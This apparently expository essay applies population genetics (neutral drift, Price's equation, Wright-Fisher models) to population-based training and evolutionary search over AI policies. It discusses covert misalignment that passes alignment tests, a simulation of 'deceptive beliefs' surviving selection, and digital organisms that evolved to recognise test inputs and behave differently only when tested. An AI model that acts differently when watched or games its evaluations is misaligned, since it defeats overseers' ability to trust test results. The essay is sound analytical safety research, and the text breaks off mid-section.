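# Neutral variation and drift in population-based training and evolutionary search over AI policies

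## Population search over policies, and what makes a variant neutral

A policy is the rule by which an artificial agent chooses its actions, usually a neural network but sometimes a computer program. One way to find a good policy is to try many candidates side by side, measure how well each does, and let the better ones replace or reshape the worse. Population-based training (PBT), genetic algorithms and evolution strategies all work roughly this way, as do newer systems in which a language model revises policies written as code. In all of them, two policies can get the same result and still behave differently in situations the measurement doesn't cover. Evolutionary biologists have argued since the late 1960s about differences that don't affect survival, which they call neutral, and some of their theory also applies to agents.

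A policy's score is the measured result that a search uses to decide whether to keep, copy or discard it. A hidden trait is a heritable property of a policy that the score does not measure. Suppose that 20 agents learn to find their way through simulated mazes, and that each agent's score is its average reward over ten test mazes, none of which contains a locked door. Ten agents have trait A, which makes them turn round at a locked door and look for another route. The other ten have trait B, which makes them push at the door until time runs out. All 20 have the same long-run average score, though luck will put some above others in any one test. Because the tests never include a locked door, A and B are neutral variants of each other. An engineer reading the scores has no reason to prefer either trait, but the agent that the search produces will have one of them.

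### The population-based training loop

Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, proposed PBT at DeepMind as a way to tune hyperparameters during training. Hyperparameters are settings that govern learning, such as the learning rate, and weights are the numbers that learning adjusts. Each member of the population has its own weights and hyperparameters and runs through a loop of five functions. *Step* updates the weights once by gradient descent. *Eval* measures the score, which for game-playing agents came from the rewards of the last ten training episodes. *Ready* checks whether the agent has trained long enough since it last passed this check, between one and ten million agent steps in those experiments. If it has, *exploit* compares the agent with the others and may replace its weights and hyperparameters with those of a better one.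 *Explore* then changes the copied hyperparameters, for instance by multiplying each at random by 1.2 or 0.8, before training resumes. At the end, PBT returns the weights with the highest score.

The members do this asynchronously, so the population never turns over all at once. For convenience, we still call one cycle of training, evaluation and copying a round.

The rule used in the *exploit* step matters most for hidden traits. Under truncation selection, an agent in the bottom 20% of the ranking copies the weights and hyperparameters of an agent drawn at random from the top 20%. In a population of 20, the bottom four copy from the top four, and the middle twelve are neither replaced nor copied. Suppose ten agents have trait A, ten have trait B, and neither trait affects the ranking. Chance then determines how many of each are in the top and bottom four. If the bottom four are three As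 and one B, and the top four are one A and three Bs, each of the four copies has a one in four chance of being an A. On average, the population moves to 8 As and 12 Bs, and the next round starts from whatever mix results.

Jaderberg and colleagues tried two other rules. In t-test selection, an agent picks another at random and copies it only if the other's last ten rewards are higher on average and the gap passes Welch's t-test, a standard check on whether two averages differ by more than noise. In a binary tournament, which they used for image-generating networks, an agent copies a randomly chosen opponent whenever the opponent's score is better. Among 20 equally able agents, truncation still replaces four per round, while the tournament replaces about ten because each agent loses half of its comparisons. Assuming a 5% significance level, the t-test would favour the opponent by mistake in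 about one comparison in 40, or one replacement every two rounds. More copying among equally able agents allows chance to change the frequency of a neutral trait more.

*Explore* leaves the weights alone, so a new copy at first behaves exactly like its source, including at locked doors, and only later training can make them differ. Jaderberg and colleagues also ran a version that copied hyperparameters but not weights. A trait stored in the weights could not have spread that way. Copying both gave the best performance on their navigation tasks. In each of the two runs whose family trees they drew, all the final agents descended from a single initial agent.

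The score also measures only current performance. Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021) showed in *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* that PBT lowers the learning rate too early, because doing so quickly raises accuracy, and ends up with a worse result. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the schedules that PBT found led to a test accuracy of 71.7%, against 76.6% for a schedule tuned by hand. The current score therefore does not measure a network's capacity for later improvement, but that capacity is not neutral, because the settings that harm it raise the score now. An unmeasured trait is neutral only if it has no link to the score at all.

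### What the other searches pass on

A genetic algorithm passes on encoded solutions, and a policy's encoding may be just the list of its weights. The survey *Neuroevolution in Deep Neural Networks* (Galván and Mooney, 2020) describes the usual cycle: a fitness function scores each individual, a selection rule picks parents (often the best of a random pool of two to seven), crossover exchanges material between two parents, and mutation makes random changes to the result. The population persists from one generation to the next, as in PBT, but the plain form of the algorithm uses no gradient descent between generations, so all new differences come from mutation and crossover. Because crossover mixes two parents, the offspring of an A and a B could have either trait, or do something at a locked door that neither parent does.

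Evolution strategies (ES), as researchers now use them on large networks, keep no population from round to round. The version that Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, study holds a single set of weights, the parent. Each round it adds random noise to the parent to make a batch of offspring, 30 in their language-model experiments, scores them, moves the parent towards the perturbations that did relatively well, and throws the offspring away. Only their standing relative to one another counts. Dailey and colleagues found long stretches of training in which all the offspring scored worse than the parent and the parent nevertheless kept improving. If ten of 20 offspring had trait A and ten had trait B, the next parent would be none of them, and there would be no share of As to carry forward. (The name once covered something closer to ordinary selection: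 the original ES of the 1960s compared one parent with one offspring and kept the better.)

In program search with a language model, new programs inherit text from their parents. In *Code Evolution for Control*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model write and rewrite short Python functions that land a simulated spacecraft. They kept a population of ten programs and scored each by its average reward over ten episodes. The model performed both mutation and crossover by writing a new program from one or more parents. These changes are more directed than random noise. The most successful variant of the method gave the model statistics on how earlier landings had failed, along with hints about the task. A rewrite aimed at a known failure may still change lines that no test runs.

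Program searches differ a good deal in which programs they keep. According to *ThetaEvolve* (2025), AlphaEvolve ranks the programs in its database by measures such as score or diversity and deletes some when the database is full. The system in *AgenticEvolve* (2026) archives every version that its language-model agents submit and also maintains a grid with the fittest program in each cell, so a variant that drops out of the grid remains in the archive. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) used the open-source engine OpenEvolve to search for rules by which a language model discards entries from its working memory. Its grid sorts programs by length and by how much their code differs, and a new program replaces the one in an occupied cell only if its score is strictly higher. If a program with trait A is already in the cell, an equally good program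 with trait B that belongs in the same cell is rejected, so which trait survives depends on which arrived first.

### Neutral theory and cryptic variation

The geneticist Motoo Kimura proposed the neutral theory of molecular evolution. Galtier (2024), in *Half a Century of Controversy*, traces it to two observations: species contain a great deal of genetic variation, and proteins change at a roughly constant rate. *Molecular Population Genetics* adds that Kimura worried that selection strong enough to maintain or drive all that variation would have put an implausible burden on populations. He concluded that most of the differences have no effect on survival or reproduction. Mutation creates them, and drift determines whether they spread or disappear. Drift is chance change in how common a variant is, which happens because each generation copies only a finite number of individuals. A variant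 reaches fixation when every member of the population carries it.

According to the theory, neutral differences accumulate at the mutation rate, whatever the size of the population. If each of N individuals has one copy of the genome and produces new neutral variants at rate μ, then Nμ new variants appear per generation. No copy has an advantage over any other, so each new variant has a 1/N chance of eventually taking over the population. Neutral differences therefore accumulate at rate Nμ × 1/N = μ.

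Tomoko Ohta later extended the theory to nearly neutral variants, which affect survival so little that chance outweighs selection when the population is small. Galtier reports that comparisons of protein changes within and between species contradict Kimura's broader claim that most of these changes are neutral, although estimates of the share due to adaptation run from nearly zero to roughly 90%. The same research supports a role for drift, because it shows that mildly harmful changes become fixed more often in species with small populations, as Ohta's version predicts. The arithmetic of copying a finite number of individuals also applies to agents, but how many of the differences between policies are neutral is a separate empirical question that protein data cannot answer.

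Neutrality can also depend on the environment. Paaby and Gibson (2016), in *Cryptic Genetic Variation in Evolutionary Developmental Genetics*, call a gene variant conditionally neutral if it has an effect in one environment and none in another. Such variants can accumulate unnoticed, forming what biologists call cryptic variation. This appears to be common. In a nematode study they cite, 59% of 308 variants that influence the activity of distant genes did so only at a particular temperature. *Cryptic variation fuels plant phenotypic change through hierarchical epistasis* also counts a variant as cryptic when its effect appears only in combination with other variants. Whether variation counts as cryptic also depends on which trait is measured. In *Wild worm embryogenesis harbors ubiquitous polygenic modifier variation*, worm strains whose embryos nearly all survived under ordinary conditions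 still differed in gene expression, but they differed in survival only after the experimenters disabled particular genes.

Biologists care about this hidden variation mostly because it can help populations adapt. According to *Kimura’s Theory of Non-Adaptive Radiation and Peto’s Paradox*, Kimura suggested that some accumulated neutral mutants become useful when a population enters a new environment. *Using genomics to characterize evolutionary potential for conservation of wild populations* describes an experiment by Hayden and colleagues in which RNA enzyme populations rich in cryptic variation adapted to a new chemical environment six times faster than populations with little.

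The difference between A and B is cryptic in this sense, and the first maze with a locked door would reveal it. The benefit of cryptic variation in biology carries over less well. A population of enzymes contains many variants, and selection can pick out the few that suit the new conditions. Someone who deploys a single trained agent has no such pool and gets whichever trait that agent happens to have.

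### Three ways to be neutral

Some changes to a policy have no effect on its behaviour. Swapping two units within a layer of a neural network, along with all their connections, changes the weights but not the output for any input. Renaming a variable in a program or adding a line that never runs also leaves its behaviour unchanged, though a later edit may cause the added line to run.

Other changes alter behaviour but not the score. The landing program that Guo and colleagues print has separate rules for high, middle and low altitude, each with its own speed of descent at which the main engine fires. At high and middle altitude it also corrects the craft's tilt. If a rewrite changes what the craft does at a tilt that none of the test episodes produces, the score stays the same, and the two programs behave differently only when that tilt occurs. Traits A and B are of this type. The difference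 can also be visible during the test, as when one agent goes left round an obstacle, another goes right, and both earn the same reward. A recording of the test would reveal that difference, but it could not reveal A or B. Jaderberg and colleagues' toy problem gives a numerical example. The score is 1.2 − (θ₀² + θ₁²), and two workers start with both θ₀ and θ₁ at 0.9. When each worker can improve only one of these numbers and there is no copying, one moves towards (0, 0.9) and the other towards (0.9, 0). Both end up scoring about 0.39, with quite different parameter values.

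The last possibility is that the score does change, but by too little for the search to act on reliably. If one lander succeeds in 70% of episodes and another in 60%, and each is tested on ten episodes, the worse one will tie with or beat the better in about 40% of comparisons. Guo and colleagues report these success rates for their best evolved program and for a neural network trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, respectively. The PPO network has the higher average reward, at 214 against 143.6, so which policy is better depends on the measure. More test episodes would reduce the noise, but population size also matters. A rule of thumb from population genetics is that a variant is nearly neutral when its proportional advantage in leaving copies is smaller than one divided by the population size, which for 20 agents is 5%.

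### Three meanings of "drift"

The literature on training neural networks uses "drift" for something other than chance changes in a population. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) measures "parameter drift" as the distance between a network's current and starting weights, divided by the length of the starting weight vector. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) uses "weight drift" in much the same sense, but once refers to a "gradient-like drift component", meaning the directed part of a movement, which is nearly the opposite of chance. Weight displacement is a clearer name for the distance.

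Biologists also use "drift" in the term "developmental system drift," which appears in Paaby and Gibson and refers to a change in the mechanism that produces a trait while the trait stays the same. The counterpart in a search over policies is a neutral walk, in which one lineage (a chain of ancestors and descendants) goes through successive mutations that leave its score unchanged.

Weight displacement, neutral walks and drift can occur separately, so the word "drift" is best reserved for chance change in how common a variant is, caused by copying a finite number of agents. An ES run can build up a large weight displacement without drift, because it carries no population of variants from one round to the next. A search that holds a single program and accepts every edit that leaves the score unchanged can go on a long neutral walk, also without drift. A PBT run with 20 agents has weight displacement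 at every training step and drift whenever one agent copies another.

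## What selection on a score does to a trait the score does not measure

Although the maze tests cannot tell trait A from trait B, copying can change how many agents have each. Around 1970 George Price, a chemist and science journalist who had taken up evolutionary theory, found an equation that splits any such change into two parts. In the form that Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, gives, it reads:

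Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is an agent's value for the trait, say 1 for A and 0 for B, and z̄ is the population average, in this case the share of As. An agent's fitness, w, is the number of agents in the next round that descend from it (counting itself if it survives), divided by the average for the population. Δz is the change from an agent's trait to the average trait of its descendants.

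The first term, the covariance of fitness and trait, is positive when agents with the trait leave more descendants than agents without it. This part of the change counts as selection in Price's equation. The second term, the average of w times Δz over all agents, includes every change in the trait between an agent and its descendants. In PBT these changes come mostly from training, because copying is exact.

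In the round of truncation described earlier, half of the 20 agents start as As, with three As in the bottom four and one in the top four. If each of the top four supplies one copy, the bottom four drop out and have w = 0, the middle twelve have w = 1, and the top four have w = 2. The average of w × z is 8/20, or 0.4, and the average of w times the average of z is 1 × 0.5, or 0.5. The covariance is the difference, −0.1, and the share of As falls from 50% to 40%.

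That covariance is negative even though A and B are neutral, because w counts the copies actually made, including those due to luck. To isolate selection, Gardner replaces each agent's w with its expected value over all the outcomes that could still occur. An A and a B with the same distribution of scores have the same expected number of descendants, so the covariance and the expected change due to selection both become zero, and any remaining change is drift. Selection on the score therefore would not help an engineer keep A if it were preferable, or remove it if it were dangerous.

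The trait can still change in a predictable direction through the second term. If training between rounds turns one in ten As into Bs and never turns Bs into As, a population that is half A falls to 45% A after one round without any selection.

Strictly, selection changes how common a trait is through the trait's covariance with the number of descendants, and a trait can affect that number even if it is uncorrelated with the score. Suppose a large population is half cautious agents and half risky ones, with the same average score, but the risky agents' scores vary twice as much. Risky agents then make up about 70% of the top fifth. A genetic algorithm that breeds its whole next generation from the top fifth would go from 50% risky agents to about 70% in one generation. Under PBT's truncation rule, risky agents also make up about 70% of the bottom fifth, so they lose as many places as they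 gain and their expected share does not change.

Critics such as Nowak and van Veelen call the Price equation a mathematical tautology. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, agrees, and says he was probably the first to call it one, but defends it as a way to separate selection from everything else. He also grants that the abstract equation does not contain enough information to follow a population through several rounds, which takes further assumptions about how traits and scores are distributed. In a search over policies, the equation is therefore useful for breaking down changes that have already happened, but forecasting later changes also requires a model. *Hybrid Evolutionary Computation for Continuous Optimization* (2013) proposes using the equation to measure how much of a search's progress comes from selection and how much from crossover and mutation.

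### A hidden trait that correlates with the score

The simplest such model assumes that scores follow a normal curve. The top 20% of a normal distribution average 1.40 standard deviations above the mean, and the bottom 20% average 1.40 below it. Replacing the bottom fifth with copies of the top fifth therefore moves a fifth of the population up by 2.80 standard deviations, which raises the mean score by 0.2 × 2.80 = 0.56. (In a population of only 20 the extremes are a little less extreme, and the figure is 0.53.)

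If a hidden trait has a correlation of ρ with the score and the two are jointly normal, an agent one standard deviation above average on the score is, on average, ρ standard deviations above average on the trait. One round of truncation therefore raises the trait's mean by 0.56ρ standard deviations. Biologists call this change a correlated response. The rise is 0.28 standard deviations for ρ = 0.5, 0.056 for ρ = 0.1, and zero for ρ = 0. A negative ρ lowers the mean.

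Selection on a score also leaves most of the variation in a weakly correlated trait. According to Dekkers's *Impact of Selection on Genetic Variance*, truncation selection reduces the variance of the measured trait within the selected group by a fraction k, and that of a correlated trait by ρ²k, where ρ is the correlation between the two. For the top 20%, k is about 0.78. The best fifth of agents therefore have about 22% of the population's variance in score, but at ρ = 0.1 they have over 99% of its variance in the unmeasured trait.

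Chance also moves the trait's mean. Suppose there are 20 agents and ρ is zero, so the bottom four and the top four are random draws with respect to the trait. In units of the trait's variance, the sum of the four removed values has a variance of 4. The sum of the four copies has a variance of 7, because two or more copies can come from the same source. The change in the population's total therefore has a variance of 11, or a standard deviation of 3.3. Dividing by 20 agents gives a typical chance change in the mean of 0.17 standard deviations per round.

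At ρ = 0.1 this chance change is three times the expected response of 0.056, and in about 37% of rounds the trait moves against the correlation. Over many rounds the expected response overtakes the chance change, because it grows in proportion to the number of rounds and the chance change grows only with the square root of that number. After nine rounds both are about 0.5. After 36 rounds the expected response is 2.0 and the chance change is 1.0, and the trait's net change is against the correlation in only about 2% of runs. At ρ = 0.3 the two are equal after a single round.

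These calculations assume that training adds enough new variation to keep the total at its starting level. Without new variation, copying among 20 agents removes about 3% of the trait's variance per round, so the response slows and eventually stops.

### The nearly neutral threshold

For a trait that agents either have or lack, population geneticists measure selection with a selection coefficient, s, which is the carriers' proportional advantage in expected descendants per round. Under truncation at 20%, s ≈ 0.56d if carriers score d standard deviations higher than non-carriers and d is small.

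Whether this advantage matters depends on the effective population size, Nₑ, which is the size of an idealised population, entirely redrawn at random each round, that would show the same amount of drift. Twenty PBT agents under truncation have an effective size of about 35, more than their actual number, because only four of them change in a round. Selection takes roughly 1/s rounds to change a trait's frequency much, while drift takes on the order of Nₑ rounds to bring a trait to fixation or eliminate it. Drift therefore usually acts faster when s × Nₑ is well below 1, making the trait nearly neutral, and selection usually acts faster when s × Nₑ is well above 1. The previous section's rule of thumb of 5% for 20 agents used their actual number, and using the effective size lowers it to about 3%.

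The threshold differs between populations. Jaderberg and colleagues used between 10 and 80 agents in their reinforcement learning experiments. Applying the formula to their truncation rule gives these values:

| Agents | Effective size | s at the threshold | Score gap at the threshold (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18 | 5.6% | 0.10 |
| 20 | 35 | 2.9% | 0.05 |
| 40 | 68 | 1.5% | 0.03 |
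| 80 | 134 | 0.7% | 0.01 |

The threshold is an order-of-magnitude estimate, and traits just above and just below it behave much alike. But population size still matters: if a trait lowers the score by 0.03 standard deviations, chance mostly determines whether it spreads among ten agents, while selection against it is fairly effective among 80. Jaderberg and colleagues found that populations of ten or fewer gave more variable and sometimes poorer results, which they attributed to greedy copying without enough diversity. The higher threshold in small populations would be another reason, since chance can then fix traits that mildly lower the score.

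Drift also depends on the copying rule. A binary tournament against random opponents raises the mean score by about 0.56 standard deviations per round, as much as truncation at 20% does. But more agents change each round, which lowers the effective size of a population of 20 from 35 to 19 and so increases drift. Miller and Goldberg's *Genetic Algorithms, Tournament Selection, and the Effects of Noise* shows that larger tournaments select more strongly, using a model that predicts the selection pressure for any number of competitors.

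### Noisy evaluation

Part of any measured score is luck, such as an easy set of test mazes, and a copy does not inherit its source's luck. Breeders have the same problem with animals that grew large on good pasture. They predict the effect of selection with the breeder's equation, R = h²S. Here S is how far the selected parents exceed the population average, R is how far their offspring exceed it, and h², the heritability, is the share of the variance that offspring can inherit. *forqs* (2013), which describes a program for simulating genomes, tested the equation by simulating truncation selection at heritabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and the responses agreed with it.

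For policies, h² is the share of the variance in measured scores that comes from real differences between agents. If h² is one half, a hidden trait that correlates at 0.1 with true ability correlates at only 0.07 with the measured score. Its expected response drops from 0.056 to 0.04 standard deviations per round. Chance changes are as large as before, so the response takes about 18 rounds to catch up with them instead of nine.

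The effect of noise depends on how the search turns scores into copies. Rattray and Shapiro, in *Noisy Fitness Evaluation in Genetic Algorithms and the Dynamics of Learning*, found that noise in the score has no effect on Boltzmann selection in an infinite population. Under Boltzmann selection, an agent's expected number of copies grows exponentially with its score. If the noise has the same distribution for every agent, it multiplies their expected numbers of copies by the same factor, so their relative shares stay the same. In a finite population, a few lucky agents can take most of the places. Under truncation, noise weakens selection even in an infinite population, because lucky agents push better ones out of the top fifth.

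Evaluation noise is different from selection noise, which is the term *Analysis of selection noise in genetic algorithms* (Gulayeva, Borrego-Díaz and Sancho-Caparrini, 2025) uses for drift. Perfect measurement would remove evaluation noise, but drift would remain if the search copied equally good agents at random.

Jaderberg and colleagues' t-test rule can reliably detect only large differences between two agents from ten episodes each. To detect a difference with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the gap in average reward must be about (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/n) standard deviations of a single episode's reward, where n is the number of episodes per agent. For ten episodes this gives 1.25. The formula uses the normal curve, and the t-test itself needs a slightly larger gap, about 1.3. Detecting a gap of 0.1 standard deviations takes about 1,570 episodes per agent.

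Selection may act over many rounds on a gap too small to detect in one comparison. With a gap of 0.1 and ten episodes each, the better of two agents has the higher average about 59% of the time. Under the t-test rule, the worse agent copies the better in about 4% of the comparisons where it could, and the better copies the worse in about 1.5% of the comparisons where it could. The rule blocks most copies in both directions, but the remaining copies still favour the better agent.

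Truncation keeps the highest-scoring agents whether or not their lead is statistically significant. Among 20 agents that are otherwise equally able, averaging over ten episodes reduces the noise, so a gap of 0.1 standard deviations of a single episode becomes 0.32 standard deviations of the measured score. The selection coefficient is then about 0.18 and s × Nₑ is about 6, well above the threshold. If the agents also differ in many other ways that affect their scores, the same gap is a smaller part of the spread, and s × Nₑ can fall to the threshold or below it. An engineer who compares two policies over ten episodes and finds no significant difference therefore cannot conclude that the difference between them is neutral.

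### A simulation of alignment tests as selection

Developers of AI models also select on measured results when they decide which models to release and build on. Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, simulated what this could do to a trait the tests do not measure. Each simulated model is a collection of "beliefs", and each belief has two numbers. Its alignment signal is how good it looks in a test, and its true value is how much good or harm it does in the world. A model's score is the average signal of the beliefs that the test questions activate. True value affects reproduction only through its correlation with the signal, ρ. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if its signal is positive and its true value negative.

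Models reproduce by Boltzmann selection, with a parameter β that sets how strongly the score affects reproduction. *Evolution of Alignment and Values*, an earlier write-up of the project, reports using 300 models, each with 50 beliefs from a pool of 3,000, evolving for 100 generations, with 50 runs for most settings. The simulation has five levels. Levels 0 and 1 draw the beliefs from a single normal distribution and vary ρ and β, first separately and then together. Level 2 replaces it with three clusters of beliefs. Level 3 adds mutation and questions that activate similar beliefs together. Level 4 changes the tests and the evaluators over time.

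At level 0, offspring are exact copies of their parents. When ρ was 0, the average true value at the end was −0.03, with a standard deviation of 0.12 between runs. This fits the Price equation, which predicts no consistent change but leaves considerable room for chance in any one run. As ρ rose to 1, the final true value climbed steadily to 0.40 and the share of deceptive beliefs fell from 35% to zero. The final score stayed between 0.39 and 0.43 throughout, so no one could have told from the scores alone whether a population's beliefs were useful or worth nothing on average.

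Eicher attributes the outcomes without mutation mainly to drift and the starting conditions. This fits the true value at ρ = 0, but the score seems to reflect selection. The average signal of 50 random beliefs has a standard deviation of about 0.14, so the best of 300 such averages should be around 0.4, and the scores ended up there. One of the best founding models was apparently copied until it took over the population. The true value of that model's beliefs should then average about ρ × 0.4. When Eicher varied β, with ρ at 0.5 according to the write-up, the final true value was between 0.17 and 0.23, close to the expected 0.2.

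This also explains why the strength of selection had little effect on the outcome. Without mutation, stronger selection can only make the population converge on the best founder sooner. Raising β from 1 to 15 made the population settle much faster, but the share of deceptive beliefs stayed between 19% and 21%. This is slightly above the starting share, which is 17% for ρ = 0.5 by Eicher's formula, 1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π. Selection raised both the average true value and the share of deceptive beliefs because it favours every belief with a positive signal, including the harmful ones.

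At level 2 the beliefs come from a benign cluster with high value and high signal, a neutral cluster with low values of both, and a deceptive cluster with negative value and high signal. Eicher calls it troubling that the final share of deceptive beliefs was 32% when the deceptive cluster supplied only 10% of the initial beliefs. The 10% counts beliefs drawn from that cluster, while the 32% counts all beliefs with a positive signal and a negative value, a description that also fits many beliefs in the neutral cluster and some in the benign one. With the spreads listed in the write-up, roughly 27% to 30% of all beliefs would have counted as deceptive by the second measure at the outset, so most of the apparent rise comes from the change of measure. When the three clusters were equally large, the final true value was about zero because the test could not distinguish benign beliefs from deceptive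 ones.

Mutation, which swapped beliefs at a rate of 1%, raised the final score at β = 15 from 0.70 to 0.96 because the population no longer depended on its founders. But true value fell slightly, from −0.058 at β = 1 to −0.083 at β = 15. Combining mutation with questions that activated similar beliefs together raised the score slightly further. Eicher suggests that low-signal beliefs can then spread alongside high-signal ones, a form of hitchhiking.

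The level 4 interventions had mixed results when Eicher tried them one at a time. New test questions aimed at common deceptive beliefs lowered the average true value by 0.06. Evaluators whose signals tracked true value more closely over time cut the share of deceptive beliefs by 4.4 percentage points but also lowered the score by 0.10. Their 0.05 gain in true value narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests. Combining both changes with mutation raised true value by 0.12 and cut the share of deceptive beliefs by 8.7 points, with no significant change in score.

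Eicher reads this as synergy but acknowledges that the experiment did not test the interventions in pairs, so it cannot establish synergy. In the write-up's settings, the combined condition also had a higher target correlation between signal and value than improving evaluators alone (0.95 against 0.9), and it updated its tests more often. These differences could explain some of its advantage.

None of the simulated models is a trained network. The simulation takes the correlation between test results and true value as an input, so it cannot show how high that correlation is for any real alignment test, and its results depend almost entirely on it. Each belief adds separately to the score and keeps the same value throughout. In a real network, further training can change many behaviours at once, and a behaviour that is harmless in one setting can be harmful in another. Eicher lists most of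 these simplifications as limits of the work. The simulation does support the conclusion that, if the tests only partly track what matters, stronger selection on them does little to improve what they miss.

### The dispute over drift into misalignment

The AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer and co-authors raise a related worry that models selected by developers on alignment metrics may drift into a kind of misalignment that the metrics do not detect. They also offer a counterargument, which is that covert misalignment is also a specific state, so there is no obvious reason for undirected change to lead there. "Drift" in this argument covers neutral walks as well as chance in copying.

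The worry about drift assumes that only a small part of the space of possible models is aligned. If so, most undirected changes to an aligned model make it misaligned. Selection removes the changes that the metrics detect and leaves the rest. In the terms of the Price equation, selection holds the measured traits in place, while the unmeasured traits have zero covariance with fitness and can drift in any direction.

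The counterargument is that random drift is unlikely to produce covert misalignment, because a covertly misaligned model has to behave well whenever it is tested and badly in some consistent way when it is not. A random change that damages a model's good behaviour will usually damage it during tests too, or make the model erratic. Both kinds of failure are easier to notice than covert misalignment.

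The disagreement depends on how often training makes aligned models covertly misaligned, relative to how often it does the reverse. Suppose that each round of training turns a fraction u of aligned models into covertly misaligned ones and a fraction v of covertly misaligned models back into aligned ones, and that both kinds score equally well. The expected share of covertly misaligned models then approaches u/(u + v), however strong the selection on the score. That share is about 9% if u is 0.1% and v is 1%, and 50% if both are 0.1%.

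The counterargument gives a reason to think that u is small. A small u alone only slows the process, because the eventual share depends on the ratio of the two rates. For the share to stay low in the long run, covert misalignment must also be easy to lose. A state that depends on many coordinated parts may well be, since damage to any part could break it. But this argument applies only to undirected change. It fails if passing the test while behaving differently elsewhere brings an advantage, because the trait then covaries positively with fitness and is no longer neutral.

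### When an unmeasured trait has a cost or benefit

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers, includes a case of this kind. Charles Ofria tried to stop self-copying computer programs from evolving to replicate faster. He tested them in an isolated environment and eliminated those whose replication rate had improved. The rates held steady at first and then began to rise again. The programs had evolved to recognise the test inputs, which were always the same, and to stop replicating when they received them.

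Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. This helped, but some programs replicated faster only when they did a certain task, and they did it only part of the time. A program that did the task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and after passing it could replicate faster. He finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage during the run and eliminating any program that would have out-replicated its ancestors.

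The test did not measure how the programs behaved outside it, but that behaviour was never neutral, because it determined how many descendants they left. In an ordinary PBT run, the score decides which agents are copied, and behaviour at a locked door does not affect this. If developers later train new agents on data from the agents that customers used most, behaviour in deployment starts to affect which traits spread, and A and B may stop being neutral even though the maze tests have not changed.

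A trait can also lower an agent's score on the tests themselves, because the same network weights produce all of the agent's behaviour. An agent that gives up quickly at locked doors may also turn back too soon at a narrow gap, and one that keeps pushing may waste time in corners. Either habit would slightly lower the reward in ordinary mazes. Exact neutrality is therefore probably rare for traits that affect behaviour, and it makes more sense to ask whether the effect on score is below the threshold for the population in question. If trait B lowers the score by 0.02 standard deviations, s is about 0.011. Among 20 agents, s × Nₑ is 0.4, and chance mostly determines whether A or B prevails. Among 200 agents under the same rule, s × Nₑ is about 3.7, and selection gradually removes B.

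The same trait can cross the threshold during a single run. Selection against it depends on how much it lowers the score relative to the spread of scores, and that spread usually narrows as copying makes the agents more alike. A loss of 0.2 reward points is 0.02 standard deviations when scores have a standard deviation of ten points, and 0.2 when they have a standard deviation of one. B could therefore be nearly neutral early in training and clearly harmful to an agent's chances later on. By then, drift may already have eliminated A, leaving no variation in the trait for selection to act on.

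## How long equal-scoring variants survive by chance

When traits A and B have no effect on the score, selection does not steadily remove either. Copying still changes how many agents have each trait, and once the last agent with a trait is gone, only further training can bring that trait back. Population genetics has two standard models of this process, Wright-Fisher and Moran. Both keep the population at a fixed size N and choose parents without regard to the trait.

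### The Wright-Fisher and Moran models

In the Wright-Fisher model, the whole population reproduces at once. Each of the N members of the new generation copies a parent drawn at random from the old one. The draws are independent, so one parent may leave several copies and another none. If k of the old members have trait A, the number of new members with it follows a binomial distribution. Buss and Clote (2004), in *Solving the Fisher-Wright and Coalescence Problems with a Discrete Markov Chain Analysis*, write the chance that exactly j of them have it as

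P(k → j) = C(N, j) (k/N)^j (1 − k/N)^(N − j)

where C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose j members out of N. With ten As among 20 agents, the next generation has ten As on average, with a standard deviation of 2.2. A trait that only one agent has disappears in a single generation 36% of the time.

The expected number of members with trait A always equals the current number, so neither trait tends to rise or fall. But without new variation, every population eventually reaches either zero or N members with trait A and stays there.

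If k of N agents start with a neutral trait, the chance that it takes over the population is its starting share, k/N. If the process runs long enough, the whole population descends from one of the N original agents. Because the copying is neutral, each original agent is equally likely to be that ancestor, and k of them have the trait. In a population of 20, a trait that starts in ten agents takes over in half of all runs, and a trait that starts in one agent takes over in 5%.

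A similar argument gives the rate at which diversity disappears. Let H be the chance that two different agents, picked at random, have different variants. LibreTexts' *Genetic Drift and Neutral Diversity*, a textbook chapter, derives its decay by asking where the two got their variants. With probability 1/N they copied the same parent and are identical. Otherwise they are as likely to differ as two agents picked from the previous generation. Each generation therefore multiplies H by 1 − 1/N, and after t generations

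H(t) = H(0) (1 − 1/N)^t

(The textbook formula has 2N instead of N because its organisms have two copies of each gene.) For 20 agents, H halves in about 14 generations, and less than 1% of it is left after 100. The formula gives the average H over many runs. In a single run, H goes up and down until one variant is fixed, then stays at zero.

A neutral trait is thus safe from systematic removal, but that doesn't preserve it for ever. Buss and Clote quote a standard approximation for the average time until one of two variants is gone, where p is the starting share of one of them:

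T ≈ −2N [p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)]

If a population of N agents is split evenly between two equal-scoring variants, one of them disappears by chance after an average of 1.39N generations, or about 28 generations for 20 agents. If only one of the 20 agents has the first variant, the average is about eight generations, and the rare variant is usually the one that disappears.

At each step of the Moran model, a copy of one randomly chosen agent replaces a randomly chosen agent, which may be the parent itself. The chance of fixation is still k/N. N steps make as many copies as one Wright-Fisher generation, but they remove about twice as much diversity, because some agents are replaced almost at once while others last a long time and leave many copies. *The mean time for absorption in a process of genetic type* credits the statistician Watterson with deriving the average time to fixation or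 loss without selection. For 20 agents split evenly between two variants, it is about 270 steps, or a little over 13 generations' worth of copying.

### Equal agents in population-based training

A round of PBT falls between the two models because it replaces more than one agent but not all of them. Suppose N agents finish their rounds together, and the m lowest-ranked each copy an agent drawn at random from the m highest-ranked. All agents have equal true scores, and chance puts them in a new random order every round.

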